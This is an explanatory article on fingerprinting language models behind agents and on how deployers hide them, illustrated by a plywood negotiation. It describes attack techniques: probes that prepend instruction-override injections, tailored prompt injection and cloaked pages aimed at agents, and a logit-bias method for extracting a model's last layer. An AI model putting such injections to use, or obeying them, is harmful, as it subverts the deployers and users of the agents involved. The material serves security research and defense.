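# How deployers can hide which language model is answering: log-probability limits, probe filters, routing, rewriting and ensembles

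## The deployer, the counterparty and what can be hidden

A large language model is a program that continues a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Companies put these models inside agents, which are software that reads messages, uses tools and acts on someone's behalf. Many agents use the same few popular models, and each model has regularities in its wording and choices. Researchers call these fingerprints because an outsider can often recognize the model from them. The deployer, who runs the agent and decides which model answers, may not want outsiders to recognize the model.

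For example, a furniture maker might use a purchasing agent to buy plywood. The agent negotiates price, delivery and payment terms with a timber merchant's sales agent. The furniture maker is the deployer. The merchant, or seller, is the counterparty, the outside party that deals with the purchasing agent and would like to know its base model. The base model is the language model underneath the agent, excluding its tools, surrounding software and system prompt (the operator's standing instructions). No law or contract in this example requires the furniture maker to disclose the base model.

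The seller can send any message, read the replies and come back next week with a new inquiry. It can also rent or download the likely models beforehand and record how each one behaves. It cannot see the system prompt or the furniture maker's logs. Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024), in *LLMmap*, an early tool for identifying models through targeted questions, wrote this situation down as

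o ~ s(LLM_v(q))

where q is the seller's message, o the reply, v the unknown version of the model, and s everything that the deployer has wrapped around it: the system prompt, the sampling settings, any documents that the software looks up and adds. The "~" means that the reply is a random draw, so the same question can bring a different answer tomorrow. The seller wants v from as few messages as possible, and s is a nuisance to it. Most defenses amount to choosing s on purpose, or to letting v change from one message to the next.

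Asking a model for its name is a poor way to identify it. Yan, Huang and Duan (2026) asked 25 models for their names, and only 8.0% of the answers were exactly right. Their method, *CAPTA*, identifies models from their choices instead.

### What the seller could gain

A seller that knows the base model can rehearse the negotiation. If the developer has published the model's weights, the seller can download a copy; otherwise it can rent the same model from the developer. It can then try several hundred opening offers overnight and use the best one in the real negotiation, and none of the tests appear in the furniture maker's logs. Pasquini and colleagues argue more generally that an attacker who works on a copy, or on the developer's own interface, avoids the application's rate limits and runs less risk of detection. The copy is imperfect for bargaining because the seller has to guess the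 system prompt, including the budget.

A less honest seller could use prompt injection, which means placing text in a message or web page that the model follows as if it were an instruction. Such text works more often when attackers tailor it to a particular model. Pasquini and colleagues demonstrated an attack that first identifies the model, then optimizes the injected text against it.

Yan and colleagues also describe cloaking, in which a website shows agents one page and human visitors another. A shop could invent a promotion that only agents see. If it also knew which model it was dealing with, it could show the false page only to models that tend to be misled by it. Yan and colleagues did not test whether any of this is profitable, and they treat exploiting an identified model as outside their scope.

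The nearest experiment on whether better information about the other side wins better terms is discouraging for the seller. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had two agents, both running on Qwen3-235B, negotiate the sale of a car over ten terms such as price, warranty and delivery date. Each side had randomly drawn preferences. In some conditions, one agent also received a ranked list of what the other side wanted, with advice to use it as leverage. Each condition had 100 negotiations, scored so that 0 is the point at which a side would walk away and 1 is its ideal deal.

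When only the seller had the list, the buyer's score rose from 0.650 to 0.719 and the seller's own score fell from 0.446 to 0.402. The share of negotiations that ended without a deal rose from 13% to 22%. The seller's loss is less than two standard errors, so it may be noise, but there is no sign of a gain. In their written reasoning, the informed agents named the other side's priorities early and mostly correctly, so a failure to understand the buyer does not explain this result. The sellers then moved toward what the buyer wanted and asked for little in return. With a second model, DeepSeek-R1, the buyer again gained (0.070) and the informed seller again did not.

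This is indirect evidence about the plywood case. The agents learned the other side's preferences, not its base model, and had to use that knowledge during the conversation. A seller who rehearses against a copy only has to count which opening did best, which doesn't take a clever sales agent. One result suggests that rehearsal could help, because the final price depended far more on the first price anyone proposed than on how much either side cared about price. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones may bargain better. An injected instruction doesn't depend on bargaining skill. The gain from identifying a model is therefore uncertain, which matters to a deployer deciding how much to spend on hiding it.

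### One message, from arrival to reply

Suppose the seller's agent writes, "We can do 400 sheets. By the way, would you choose oak, birch, walnut or ash for a showroom floor?" The second sentence is a probe, a message sent to identify the model, though it looks like small talk.

The message first reaches the furniture maker's server, which can limit who may ask and how often, for example by requiring an account or capping the number of messages per hour. A filter can then compare the message with known kinds of probe and block any match with a refusal or a stock reply. The showroom question would probably pass the filter.

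Next comes the choice of model. A deployer with several models at hand can install a router, software that decides which of them answers a given query. The chosen model computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities,

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

and the software draws the next token from them. The temperature T sets how often less likely tokens come up. The deployer can change T, or combine the probabilities of several models before drawing, which is one way to build an ensemble. A deployer who rents its model has less room here, because the provider does the drawing and offers only certain settings.

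A second model can reword the generated text before the reply is sent. The reply comes with metadata, which can include the model's name, the number of tokens used, and the log-probabilities (the logarithms of the p_i above), depending on the interface. The deployer can strip these fields, but the seller can still measure how long the reply took.

These interventions affect different kinds of evidence. Rewording "Birch, please" as "We would go for birch" disguises the prose but doesn't change the choice of birch, so a seller who records only the choice still has the same evidence.

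### Hiding, impersonating and removing a planted fingerprint

The literature often treats several aims as one. A deployer may want to hide which model answers, so that the seller can only guess. It may want its model to pass for another specific model. Or it may want to remove a planted fingerprint, a secret trigger and response that a developer trained into a model to recognize it later.

A model can impersonate another and still be identifiable. Suppose that the furniture maker runs model A and disguises it so well that the seller's classifier answers "B" every time. The classifier's accuracy on A is zero, which is better for the deployer than chance. But because the error is consistent, a seller who learns of the disguise can collect examples of disguised A and genuine B and train a new classifier to separate them. If that classifier succeeds, the model is no longer hidden. A deployer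 may also be able to hide its model without impersonating another, for example by mixing the answers of five models so that the seller can only guess.

With a planted fingerprint, the furniture maker faces a different opponent, usually the developer, who holds the secret trigger and wants to know whether the furniture maker is running its model without a license. *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models*, a survey by Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), separates such "invasive" fingerprints from "intrinsic" ones, which a model has without anyone's intervention. Text watermarks, by contrast, are statistical signals for tracing a piece of text, not for establishing who owns a model. If the furniture maker retrains the model until the trigger stops working, the developer's test fails, but the model may still favor the same phrases and the same wood, which would let the seller recognize it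 as before. Conversely, a filter against known probes does nothing against a trigger that only the developer knows.

Xu and colleagues say a good fingerprint should survive changes to the model, such as further training or merging with another model, and changes to the interaction, such as altered inputs or a different sampling method. A deployer who rents a model mainly changes the interaction. Deployers can retrain a model only if they hold its weights or their provider offers retraining.

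### How to tell whether a model is hidden

The most common measure is identification accuracy, the share of cases in which the identifier names the right model. This figure means little unless it is compared with the accuracy of guessing. With 42 equally likely candidates, a random guess is right 2.4% of the time, so a defense that cuts the seller's accuracy from 95% to 40% still leaves it about seventeen times as accurate as guessing. In practice, some models are more widely used than others, which makes guessing easier. If half of all purchasing agents ran on one model, a seller who always named that model would be right half the time without sending a message.

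Accuracy also depends on whether the list of candidates is closed, meaning that it always includes the true model, or open, meaning that it may not. An open list is harder because the identifier must be able to return "none of these" or handle models it was not trained on. Pasquini and colleagues reached 95% accuracy on a closed list of 42 models, and 81% when they matched a model their classifier had not been trained on against a stored signature. An open list also forces a trade-off between missing unknown models and wrongly rejecting known ones. Yan and colleagues tested an open list with 20 known and 5 unknown models. When they raised the permitted rate of wrongly rejecting known models from 1% to 10%, detection of unknown models rose from 79.7% to 94.5%, but correct identification of known models fell from 98.6% to 89.8%.

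Other studies address a yes-or-no question, either whether the model is X or whether it is the one the provider promised. The second question is about model substitution, in which a provider serves a different model from the one the customer paid for. The usual measures are as follows.

| Measure | What it gives | Value if the model is fully hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, closed list | Share of correct names | 1 divided by the number of equally likely candidates |
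| Statistical power | Probability that a test detects a difference that is really there | The test's false-alarm rate, often 5% |
| AUC (area under the curve) | Probability that a random sample from model X scores higher as "X" than a random sample from another model | 0.5 |
| Equal error rate | Error at the threshold where false acceptances and false rejections are equally frequent | 50% |

Power grows with the number of queries, so power that is low after 20 messages may no longer be low after 2,000. AUC averages over all thresholds, so a seller who can act on a few confident identifications may succeed even with a mediocre AUC.

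All these figures depend on who is trying to identify the model. A classifier trained on undisguised answers can fail on disguised ones just because it hasn't seen any before. A harder test of the defense uses an adaptive identifier, a counterparty that knows the defense and changes its probes or retrains its classifier in response.

Any gain in secrecy has to be weighed against added latency, lower quality and expense. Added latency is the extra time between the seller's message and the reply. Lower quality is usually measured as a drop on a standard test of ability; for the furniture maker, it would mean paying more for plywood. The expense comes from extra models and extra calls.

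### An older disguise

Network engineers faced a similar problem about 25 years ago. Each operating system handles the details of internet traffic slightly differently, and the scanning program Nmap used nine tests of these details to match a remote computer against more than 450 known systems. An attacker could list the machines running a given system and wait for someone to find a flaw in it.

Smart, Malan and Jahanian (2000), in *Defeating TCP/IP Stack Fingerprinting*, built a "fingerprint scrubber" that sat between a local network and the internet and standardized outgoing traffic. It put the optional fields of each packet header into a fixed order, cut error messages to one length and shifted each connection's sequence numbers by a random amount. It also dropped probes that did not open a connection in the normal way. Nmap correctly identified a computer running FreeBSD without the scrubber,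 but returned 14 guesses, all wrong, when the scrubber was in place. Throughput was about 87 megabits per second in both cases, though the link was the bottleneck.

The scrubber left application-level clues alone, including the greeting in which many machines announced their system. It also did not block timing probes in general. A scanner could pretend to lose a packet and watch how the other machine recovered, and small random delays would have slowed the traffic without reliably hiding the difference. Smart and colleagues considered making every machine look like one particular secure system, but judged this harder than removing clues, because a plausible imitation needs false details in many places. They tested the scrubber against unmodified Nmap, not a scanner rebuilt to beat it. *A practical approach for defeating Nmap OS-Fingerprinting* (Barroso Berrueta, 2003) covered alternatives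 such as IP Personality, and *Protocol Scrubbing* (Watson, Smart and colleagues, 2004) placed the scrubber in a wider family of filters.

Pasquini and colleagues took LLMmap's name and much of its method from Nmap, but the defense transfers less well. The scrubber could standardize the order of the header fields with almost no downside, because nobody who loads a web page cares about it. In the plywood negotiation, most of the identifying material is the reply itself, so standardizing it would change what the purchasing agent tells the seller. The closest equivalent to the header fields is the metadata around the text, especially the log-probabilities, which a negotiation doesn't need.

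## 2024: providers restrict log-probabilities

Logits are the scores z that a model turns into token probabilities. At temperature 1, the log-probability of token i is its logit z_i minus a term that is the same for every token:

log p_i = z_i − log Σ_j exp(z_j)

A token with a probability of 0.5 has a log-probability of −0.69, and one with a probability of 0.01 has a log-probability of −4.61. A token's log-probability is its logit minus a term that is the same for all tokens, so the difference between any two log-probabilities equals the difference between their logits.

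In early 2024, several companies' APIs returned the log-probabilities of the few most likely tokens. Many also accepted a logit bias, a number that the customer adds to the logits of chosen tokens before the software samples one. In OpenAI's example, a model completing "Once upon a" writes "midnight dreary" instead of "time" when the tokens for "time" have a bias of −100.

### Why the scores identify a model

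The earlier layers of a model condense the whole conversation into a list of d numbers, called the hidden state h. The last layer multiplies h by a fixed matrix W, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary, to produce the logits z = Wh. The vocabulary may hold 100,000 tokens while d is only a few thousand, so the model can't produce every combination of logits. Its logits stay inside a d-dimensional subspace determined by W, and two separately trained models are very unlikely to share the same subspace.

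Suppose a model has a vocabulary of only four tokens, oak, birch, walnut and ash, and its hidden state consists of two numbers, h₁ and h₂. Its last layer gives oak a logit of 0, birch h₁, walnut h₂ and ash h₁ + 2h₂. An outsider doesn't know these rules and sees only log-probabilities. For h = (1, 1) the logits are 0, 1, 1 and 3, and the log-probabilities are −3.28, −2.28, −2.28 and −0.28. The outsider subtracts oak's log-probability from the other three and does the same for two more outputs.

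| Output | Birch minus oak | Walnut minus oak | Ash minus oak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

The third row is the sum of the first two. Any further output from this model will also be a combination of those two rows, so the outsider can conclude that d = 2 and that the two rows span the model's plane. Another output, of unknown origin, has gaps of 3, 0 and 1. The only combination that matches the 3 and the 0 is row 1 plus row 2, which gives 3 for ash, not 1. The outsider can therefore tell, without knowing the prompt or W, that the output came from another model.

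With a real model, the outsider collects somewhat more than d complete outputs and counts how many are independent. Rounding errors make this count unreliable, so researchers use singular value decomposition, which measures how much the data vary along each independent direction. These singular values drop sharply after the d-th. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues tested this on six open models in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024). For five of the models, their estimate of d was within one of the true value. For GPT-2 Small, they found 757 instead of 768, and traced the difference to the model itself, which effectively uses only 757 dimensions.

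In *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024), Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta used the subspace to recognize models. They compared an output from a small open model, Pythia-70m, with versions of the model saved at different points in training. The output fitted only the version that had produced it, not those saved just before and after. A system prompt doesn't disguise a model from this test, because it changes h but not W. Retraining the last layer does change the subspace.

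### What the researchers recovered from OpenAI's models

No commercial API known to Carlini and colleagues returned a complete set of logits. They got around this with the logit bias. Let R be the likeliest token. The customer adds a large bias B to four other tokens, which pushes them into the top five alongside R, and reads off the five log-probabilities y. For each biased token i,

z_i − z_R = y_i − y_R − B

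The next query does the same for four more tokens. Recovering one complete output for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens takes 25,000 queries, but finding d alone requires only slightly more than d of those tokens. Carlini and colleagues ran the attack on five of OpenAI's models with the company's permission.

| Model | Size of hidden state (d) | Cost of finding d | Cost of the whole last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
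| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five sizes were right and asked the researchers not to publish the last two. The recovered layer is a small part of the model, and it matches the real one only up to multiplication by an unknown d × d matrix. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the attack to the layers beneath.

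Finlayson and colleagues worked on the same problem at the same time and did publish an estimate for gpt-3.5-turbo. They collected nearly 6,000 outputs and found the drop between 4,600 and 4,650. They guessed that the true size was 4,096, because designers usually choose powers of two, and that about 500 faulty outputs had inflated the count. This guess is plausible but unconfirmed.

They estimated that collecting the subspace of such a model would cost $512 if the API always gave the same answer to the same query. OpenAI's API didn't, apparently because several slightly different copies of the model were answering. Allowing for four copies raised the estimate to $2,724. A customer pays this only once, and then needs about 800 calls for each further complete output. Anyone can reuse a published subspace.

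### What the providers changed

Carlini and colleagues proposed several countermeasures, some of which protect the model's weights better than its identity. In one, the provider pads the last layer with extra directions filled with random noise, which made GPT-2 Small appear to have a hidden state of 1,024 numbers instead of 768. This hides the model's size, but the padded subspace is presumably still unique to that model, so a customer could recognize the model by it. Adding enough noise to the logits themselves would stop the attack but make the logits somewhat less useful.

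The simpler options restrict the API. A provider can remove logit bias, replace it with a list of forbidden tokens, or reject requests that combine logit bias with log-probabilities, since the combination makes the attack about ten times cheaper. In theory, removing log-probabilities alone isn't enough to stop the attack. A customer can raise a token's bias step by step until the model outputs that token, and the bias required reveals the gap between its logit and the top token's. The best version of this search needed 3.7 queries per logit, versus 0.25 with log-probabilities.

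Finlayson and colleagues knew of no way to recover complete outputs without logit bias, but removing it would take away a feature customers use to block unwanted words and steer the text. A model with a different kind of last layer would also be safe, but the provider would have to train it from scratch. They recommended leaving the access in place because customers could use it to detect unannounced changes to a model and because, they thought, a competitor would gain little from knowing d.

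OpenAI and Google both modified their APIs after Carlini and colleagues warned them. In *Logit_bias does not work now*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user reported that since March 3, 2024, logit bias still influenced the text but no longer altered the returned log-probabilities. Another thread, *Does logit_bias remove tokens from top_logprobs?*, dates the change to about March 4 and links it to the research on recovering the last layer. Customers could still see the log-probabilities of the most likely tokens but could no longer use the bias to get those of other tokens.

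### A signature that is harder to forge

A deployer who passes on log-probabilities could try to impersonate another model by shifting them into that model's subspace. This is feasible because the deployer can learn the subspace from the other model's API. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) describes a second regularity that is much harder to copy.

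Nearly all current models normalize the hidden state, or scale it to a fixed length, before the last layer. The normalized states lie on a sphere, which W stretches and rotates into a high-dimensional ellipse, so each model's logits lie on a particular ellipse inside its subspace. One complete vector of log-probabilities is enough to check whether an output fits a model's ellipse. Finlayson and colleagues tested this on Olmo 2, Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 and gpt-oss, after projecting each model's outputs into the other models' subspaces. The true source's outputs still fit its ellipse better by several orders of magnitude.

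A forger first has to work out the ellipse, and the number of outputs this requires grows with the square of d. At OpenAI's September 2025 prices, the outputs would cost $1,056 for babbage-002, about $150,000 for gpt-3.5-turbo and $16.5 million for a hypothetical 70-billion-parameter model priced like GPT-4 Turbo. A rough extrapolation suggests that fitting the ellipse for a model of that size would then take thousands of years with the software used in the study.

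Cost also limits anyone trying to identify a model. They could compute the ellipse of an open-weight model from its published weights, but could not afford to extract that of a large closed model. A deployer who only wants to hide its model doesn't need to forge another model's signature. It can destroy the signature by altering the returned log-probabilities, or omit them so that there is nothing to check.

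### Who still returns log-probabilities

A study of model substitution, *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025), compared what eleven services offered in March 2025.

| Service | Control over sampling | Log-probabilities returned |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Partial | Top 20 |
| DeepSeek | Partial | Top 20 |
| Google Vertex AI | Full | Top 5 |
| Anyscale | Full | Top 5 |
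| Hugging Face | Full | Top 5 |
| Together.ai | Full | Single token |
| Cohere | Full | Single token |
| Anthropic | Partial | None |
| Mistral | Partial | None |
| AWS Bedrock | Full | None |
| Nebius AI | Full | None |

In October 2025, Finlayson and colleagues described OpenAI as the only major commercial provider that still gave access to log-probabilities, though only for a handful of models and through workarounds. This doesn't match the entries for Google and DeepSeek. The researchers may have been applying a stricter standard, because their method needs the log-probabilities of thousands of chosen tokens, and a list of the top 5 or 20 is far too short.

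Whether OpenAI provides log-probabilities now depends on the model. OpenAI's *Create a model response*, the reference page for its Responses API, still listed them as an optional output in September 2026. But according to OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, support for such settings differs between models, particularly newer reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. A user in *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?* confirmed that a request for the top 20 log-probabilities worked on GPT-4.1 nano, which is not a reasoning model. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, another user posted the error message that GPT-5 series models typically return, "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models," but did get some log-probabilities from GPT-5.1. The entries above for Google, DeepSeek, Anthropic and Mistral date from March 2025 and may no longer hold.

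*What do your logits know?* (2026) examined yes-or-no questions about images and found that even moderately long lists of top logits carried information about image features irrelevant to the answer. The paper studied leaks about the input, not the model's identity.

### What honest users lose

Suppose a company uses a model to sort incoming email into orders and complaints. With log-probabilities, one call returns both the label and the model's confidence in it, say 0.93, so the company can send doubtful cases to a person. It can also check calibration, such as whether labels with a confidence of 0.9 are right nine times out of ten. Without log-probabilities, it has to ask the same question many times and count the answers, or find another measure of confidence. One developer in *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* was looking for an alternative measure after finding that GPT-5 no longer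 returned log-probabilities.

Restricting log-probabilities also makes evaluation more expensive. Cai and colleagues measured how much scores vary on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, by simulating 100 runs from the probabilities of the answer letters. A tester who receives only text has to pay for every run.

Auditors lose what Cai and colleagues consider the strongest software check against model substitution, although differences in hardware and software make its results less clear. They also lose a method Finlayson and colleagues proposed for tracking model updates. If a model's logits change but its subspace doesn't, the provider has probably changed a hidden prompt or retrained only part of the model. A changed subspace suggests that retraining reached the last layer.

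The provider's customers bear these losses. A deployer who strips log-probabilities from its agent's replies can still use them internally, so the furniture maker loses almost nothing by adopting this defense.

### What the text alone gives away

Restricting log-probabilities also helps the furniture maker very little. The 2024 restrictions protected providers against their own customers, and the timber merchant isn't a provider's customer in this negotiation. It receives the purchasing agent's messages, which never came with log-probabilities.

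It can, however, estimate probabilities by asking the same question repeatedly and counting the answers. If the true probability of an answer is p, the standard error after n independent samples is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

If a token has a probability of 0.5, estimating it from 100 samples gives a standard error of 0.05, and reducing that to 0.005 takes 10,000 samples. A token with a probability of one in a million will rarely appear. Sampling is therefore impractical for recovering a subspace, which requires precise values for thousands of unlikely tokens. But a seller who only wants to recognize a model can look at its common answers.

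Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, showed how much such answers reveal about a model. He gave 165 models ten tasks, such as picking a random number between 1 and 100, a random city or a favorite color, or flipping a coin. He used four languages, which made 40 combinations, or cells, and sampled most models 30 times in each. Models are bad at choosing randomly, and their biases differ. Asked in English for a number between 1 and 100, Qwen3-Max answered 42 all 30 times, Claude Sonnet 5 mostly chose 47, and Llama 3.3 favored 53. Collecting all of the replies, about 326,000, cost $34.44.

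Bruckner compared sets of answers using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a distance that is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no answer in common. Within a single cell, the distance was typically 0.075 between two halves of the same model's answers and 0.489 between answers from different models. He then tested claims of the form "this is model X" by accepting any claim whose average distance fell below a threshold. The equal error rate was 7.3% with all 40 cells, 10.6% with eight cells (about 120 one-word replies), and 23.3% with a single cell.

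An equal error rate of 7.3% is less useful for picking one model out of many. A merchant who tested a reply against all 165 models at that threshold could expect about twelve wrong models to pass, usually along with the right one. When Bruckner assigned models to families by their nearest neighbor, he was right 59.5% of the time, compared with 18.4% by chance. The method works best for a merchant who already suspects a particular model and wants to confirm it.

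Renaming a model doesn't prevent this. The distance between Palmyra X5, which the company Writer markets as its own model, and an open-weight Qwen model was 0.141, about the usual distance between two halves of one model's answers. Bruckner presents this as a statistical finding, not an accusation.

His conditions made identification easier than it would be in a negotiation. He asked each question in a new conversation, at temperature 1, under his own system prompt, which required one-word answers. A purchasing agent runs under the furniture maker's system prompt, and it can see its earlier answers in the same conversation, so its replies aren't independent samples. The AUC also fell from 0.971 to 0.880 when the reference answers came from a different company hosting the same model.

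Bruckner also switched reasoning off and left out models that don't allow this, so the error rates may not apply to an agent that reasons before it replies. The merchant would also need to make 120 requests for random colors, cities and numbers, which would be hard to fit into a conversation about plywood.

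## 2024–2025: filtering known probes and limiting queries

A merchant who asked 120 one-word questions during a plywood negotiation would soon attract attention, but LLMmap needs only eight messages to identify a model. It can also work with unfamiliar system prompts. Pasquini and colleagues released it as a preprint in July 2024 and presented it at the USENIX Security Symposium in 2025. A deployer can respond to such a tool by blocking its probes or limiting how many messages anyone may send.

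### How LLMmap works

A good probe has two properties. Different models answer it differently, and any one model keeps answering it in much the same way, whatever system prompt and settings surround it. If d is a distance between two answers, the first property means that the average

E[ d(LLM_v(q), LLM_v′(q)) ]

over pairs of models v and v′ is large. The second means that the average

E[ d(s(LLM_v(q)), s′(LLM_v(q))) ]

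over pairs of configurations s and s′ is small. "What is the capital of France?" lacks the first property, because every model answers Paris. "Write a poem" lacks the second, because even one model rarely writes the same poem twice.

Pasquini and colleagues found useful probes in five families.

| Family | Example | What distinguishes the models |
|---|---|---|
| Maker and name | "Who created you?" | Some models name the wrong company, and Google's Gemma models decline in unusual wording |
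| Training | "What's your data cutoff date?" | Models often invent an answer, and different models invent different ones |
| Harmful requests | "Tell me how to build a bomb." | Each model words its refusal in its own way, almost regardless of the system prompt |
| Mild controversy | A true-or-false question about climate change | Models give careful, fairly long answers that vary little with the system prompt |
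| Malformed input | A greeting that mixes French, English and Spanish | Models differ in which language they reply in |

They also put a prompt injection in front of some probes, telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions. This made the answers depend less on the system prompt and raised accuracy by 4% for the question about the model's creator. A search program then built a final set of eight probes from a pool of about 50, each time adding the one that improved accuracy most.

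To identify a model, LLMmap sends the eight probes and passes each probe and each answer through an embedding model. The embedding model turns each text into a list of 1,024 numbers, and similar texts get similar lists. A small neural network condenses each probe-answer pair to 384 numbers and combines the eight pairs into a single list. This network takes up about 30 megabytes and runs on an ordinary computer. It can handle reworded probes because its input includes the probe as well as the answer.

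To train the network, the researchers simulated applications built on 42 models. They gave each model 75 configurations, which varied the system prompt, the temperature and the surrounding software, and collected eight answers per configuration, for a total of 25,200. They kept separate system prompts for the test.

The closed version of LLMmap picks one of the 42 names. It was right 95.3% of the time with all eight probes and about 90% with the first three. Its worst result was about 85%, for Llama-3-70B-Instruct, and the errors were mostly confusions with a retrained version of the same model. These results are for 2024 models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

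The open version stores the final list of numbers as the model's signature. Training makes signatures from the same model more alike and signatures from different models less alike. To identify an unknown agent, LLMmap finds the nearest signature in its database, so anyone can add a new model without retraining the network. Accuracy was 91% for models seen in training, compared with 81% for new models. Another classifier, which predicts whether the database contains the unknown model, was right 82% of the time on ten newer models.

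### Filtering the answers

The furniture maker could block any message that matches one of LLMmap's eight probes, but the merchant can rephrase a probe or ask about a different crime instead of bombs. Pasquini and colleagues therefore tested a filter that checks outgoing answers. It flagged answers that contained any part of a model or vendor name, or a stock refusal such as "I cannot provide". One version of the defense replaced each flagged answer with the fixed sentence "I cannot answer that.", and the other replaced it with an answer from a model chosen at random from the pool.

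Three of the eight probes, including the two that are most informative on their own, ask for the model's identity or for something harmful. Both versions of the defense cut LLMmap's accuracy by more than half, and the random substitute cut it further than the fixed sentence.

Suppose the merchant's classifier is choosing between models A and B, and the unfiltered answers point to A. The fixed sentence is the same for both models, so it doesn't change the classifier's choice. A substitute answer from B, however, counts as evidence for B and may outweigh the other answers. The substitute has this advantage over the fixed sentence only if the merchant doesn't know about the defense. If the substitute is always drawn at random from the same pool, it carries no information about the real model, and an informed merchant can ignore it.

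Pasquini and colleagues tested such an adaptive identifier. When they replaced the two filtered families with probes from the others, accuracy returned to roughly what the original set achieved without a filter. They then dropped specialized probes and drew three sets of 30 prompts at random from Stanford Alpaca, a collection of 52,000 everyday instructions. These included requests to recommend a movie and to compare a hybrid car with an electric one. Each prompt was less informative than a specialized probe, but 30 together reached about 90% accuracy.

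This is a serious problem for any filter, because an identifier can draw a new set of ordinary prompts each time, so the deployer has no list to block and no odd wording to look for. But the identifier must retrain the network for each set, which takes 94,500 answers at 75 configurations per model. A merchant could presumably do the same with questions that buyers hear every day, although the Alpaca prompts were general requests to a chatbot, with no budget or deadline set for the answers.

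### Whether a model can keep its function and lose its fingerprint

Pasquini and colleagues doubt that any practical defense can fully hide a model while keeping it useful. A language model's fingerprint lies in its answers, and changing the answers changes what the model does, unlike reordering the fields in a packet header.

In one sense this is true by definition, because enough samples will distinguish any two models unless they give every possible answer with the same probability. But a deployer doesn't need to preserve every probability. The furniture maker needs its agent to get the price, quantity and delivery date right, and doesn't care whether it opens with "Certainly" or "Thanks for the offer." The argument works only if the features that identify a model are also the ones that make it useful. This overlap is more plausible for choices than for wording, since an agent that favors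 birch can hide this only by sometimes buying something else.

An experiment in the same paper's appendix measured how far the signatures of five retrained versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had moved from the original's. The signature moved least in an "abliterated" version, whose makers had removed the tendency to refuse harmful requests. It moved most in UltraMedical, a version retrained on medical data. UltraMedical's answers had started to name OpenAI as its developer, and it still refused to explain bomb-making, but in different words.

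Pasquini and colleagues conclude that general retraining changes the signature most because it changes answers of every kind, while a narrow change leaves most answers alone. That seems right, but it doesn't link the fingerprint to the model's usefulness. Removing the refusals greatly changes what a model will do, but it barely affected the signature. A false claim about the developer wouldn't change the answers to a doctor's questions, yet the researchers thought it especially misleading to the classifier. The signature seems to depend on how many of the probes get a different answer, whether or not the difference matters to a user. The experiment can't support a stronger conclusion, because it covered only five versions of one small model and measured distances instead of identification rates.

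### Fewer probes, and probes on the subject

Kurian, Holland and Oesch (2025), in *Attacks & Defenses Against LLM Fingerprinting*, tried to fingerprint models with fewer probes. They had Llama 3.3 70B write a pool of 50 questions, including one about universal basic income and one asking for a Python function. They then used reinforcement learning (trial and error with a reward) to train a program to pick a small set from this pool. The reward rose with the accuracy of an LLMmap classifier trained on the chosen questions and fell if the set grew too large. They also tested a defense in which a second model rewords the answers.

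The three questions the program selected identified the right model in 169 of 180 attempts (93.9%), with 20 attempts on each of nine models. Three questions drawn at random from the same pool did so in 148 attempts (82.2%). More than a third of the improvement came from one model, SmolLM2, which went from 5 correct identifications to 13.

The nine models were small, with at most 10.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and the researchers varied only the sampling settings, not the system prompt. LLMmap's first three probes had already reached about 90% accuracy on a harder task, identifying 42 models with unfamiliar system prompts. The result for random questions is therefore the more worrying one for a deployer, because it shows that an identifier can do fairly well without choosing its questions carefully.

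All of these questions would still look strange in a conversation about plywood. Li, Zhang and Meng (2026), in *AdaptPrint*, a preprint of August 2026, solved this by writing new questions for each target. An auxiliary model first writes a question that suits the service, such as one for a shopping assistant that weighs a customer's preferences against practical limits. The question should lead to one line of reasoning, so that a model answers it consistently, but leave room for models to differ. AdaptPrint sends it to the target and then compares the answer with those of the candidate models in three ways:

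- Each candidate answers the same question.
- Each candidate receives the beginning of the target's answer and continues it, and AdaptPrint compares the continuation with what the target really wrote. It does this from three starting points and keeps the two best scores.
- The auxiliary model writes a follow-up question. The target answers it, and so does each candidate after receiving the first question and the target's first answer.

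Each comparison weights similarity in meaning and shared word sequences equally, and the candidate with the highest total is selected. The second and third comparisons help when the system prompt is unknown, because the target's answer already reflects that prompt. A candidate given that answer is therefore closer to the target's situation than one given only the question.

Li and colleagues tested 12 target models under 18 system prompts, with 27 candidate models. With one initial question, which requires two messages to the target, the method identified the right model in 56% to 66% of cases. Three initial questions, or six messages, raised this to 80.6%, and the right model was among the top five in 92.1% of cases. The calls cost about $0.044 per target. The method also traced two retrained versions of Llama 3.1 8B back to that model in 8 of 12 tests.

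In the same test, LLMmap was right only 36.6% of the time when its reference signatures came from a single general system prompt. With signatures from the study's other system prompts and only 12 candidates, it reached 57.4%, compared with 87.0% for AdaptPrint. These figures come from a rival method's developers, and the tests combined newer models with longer, more complicated system prompts, so they don't show how much of the decline is due to the models. Still, LLMmap's 95.3% shouldn't be taken as its accuracy against a current agent.

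The same study ran both methods' questions through filters that companies already use.

| Filter | LLMmap probes flagged | AdaptPrint questions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard, which looks for prompt injection | 3 of 8 | 0 of 48 |
| OpenAI's jailbreak check | 4 of 8 | 0 of 48 |
| OpenAI's off-topic check | 133 of 144 | 3 of 54 |

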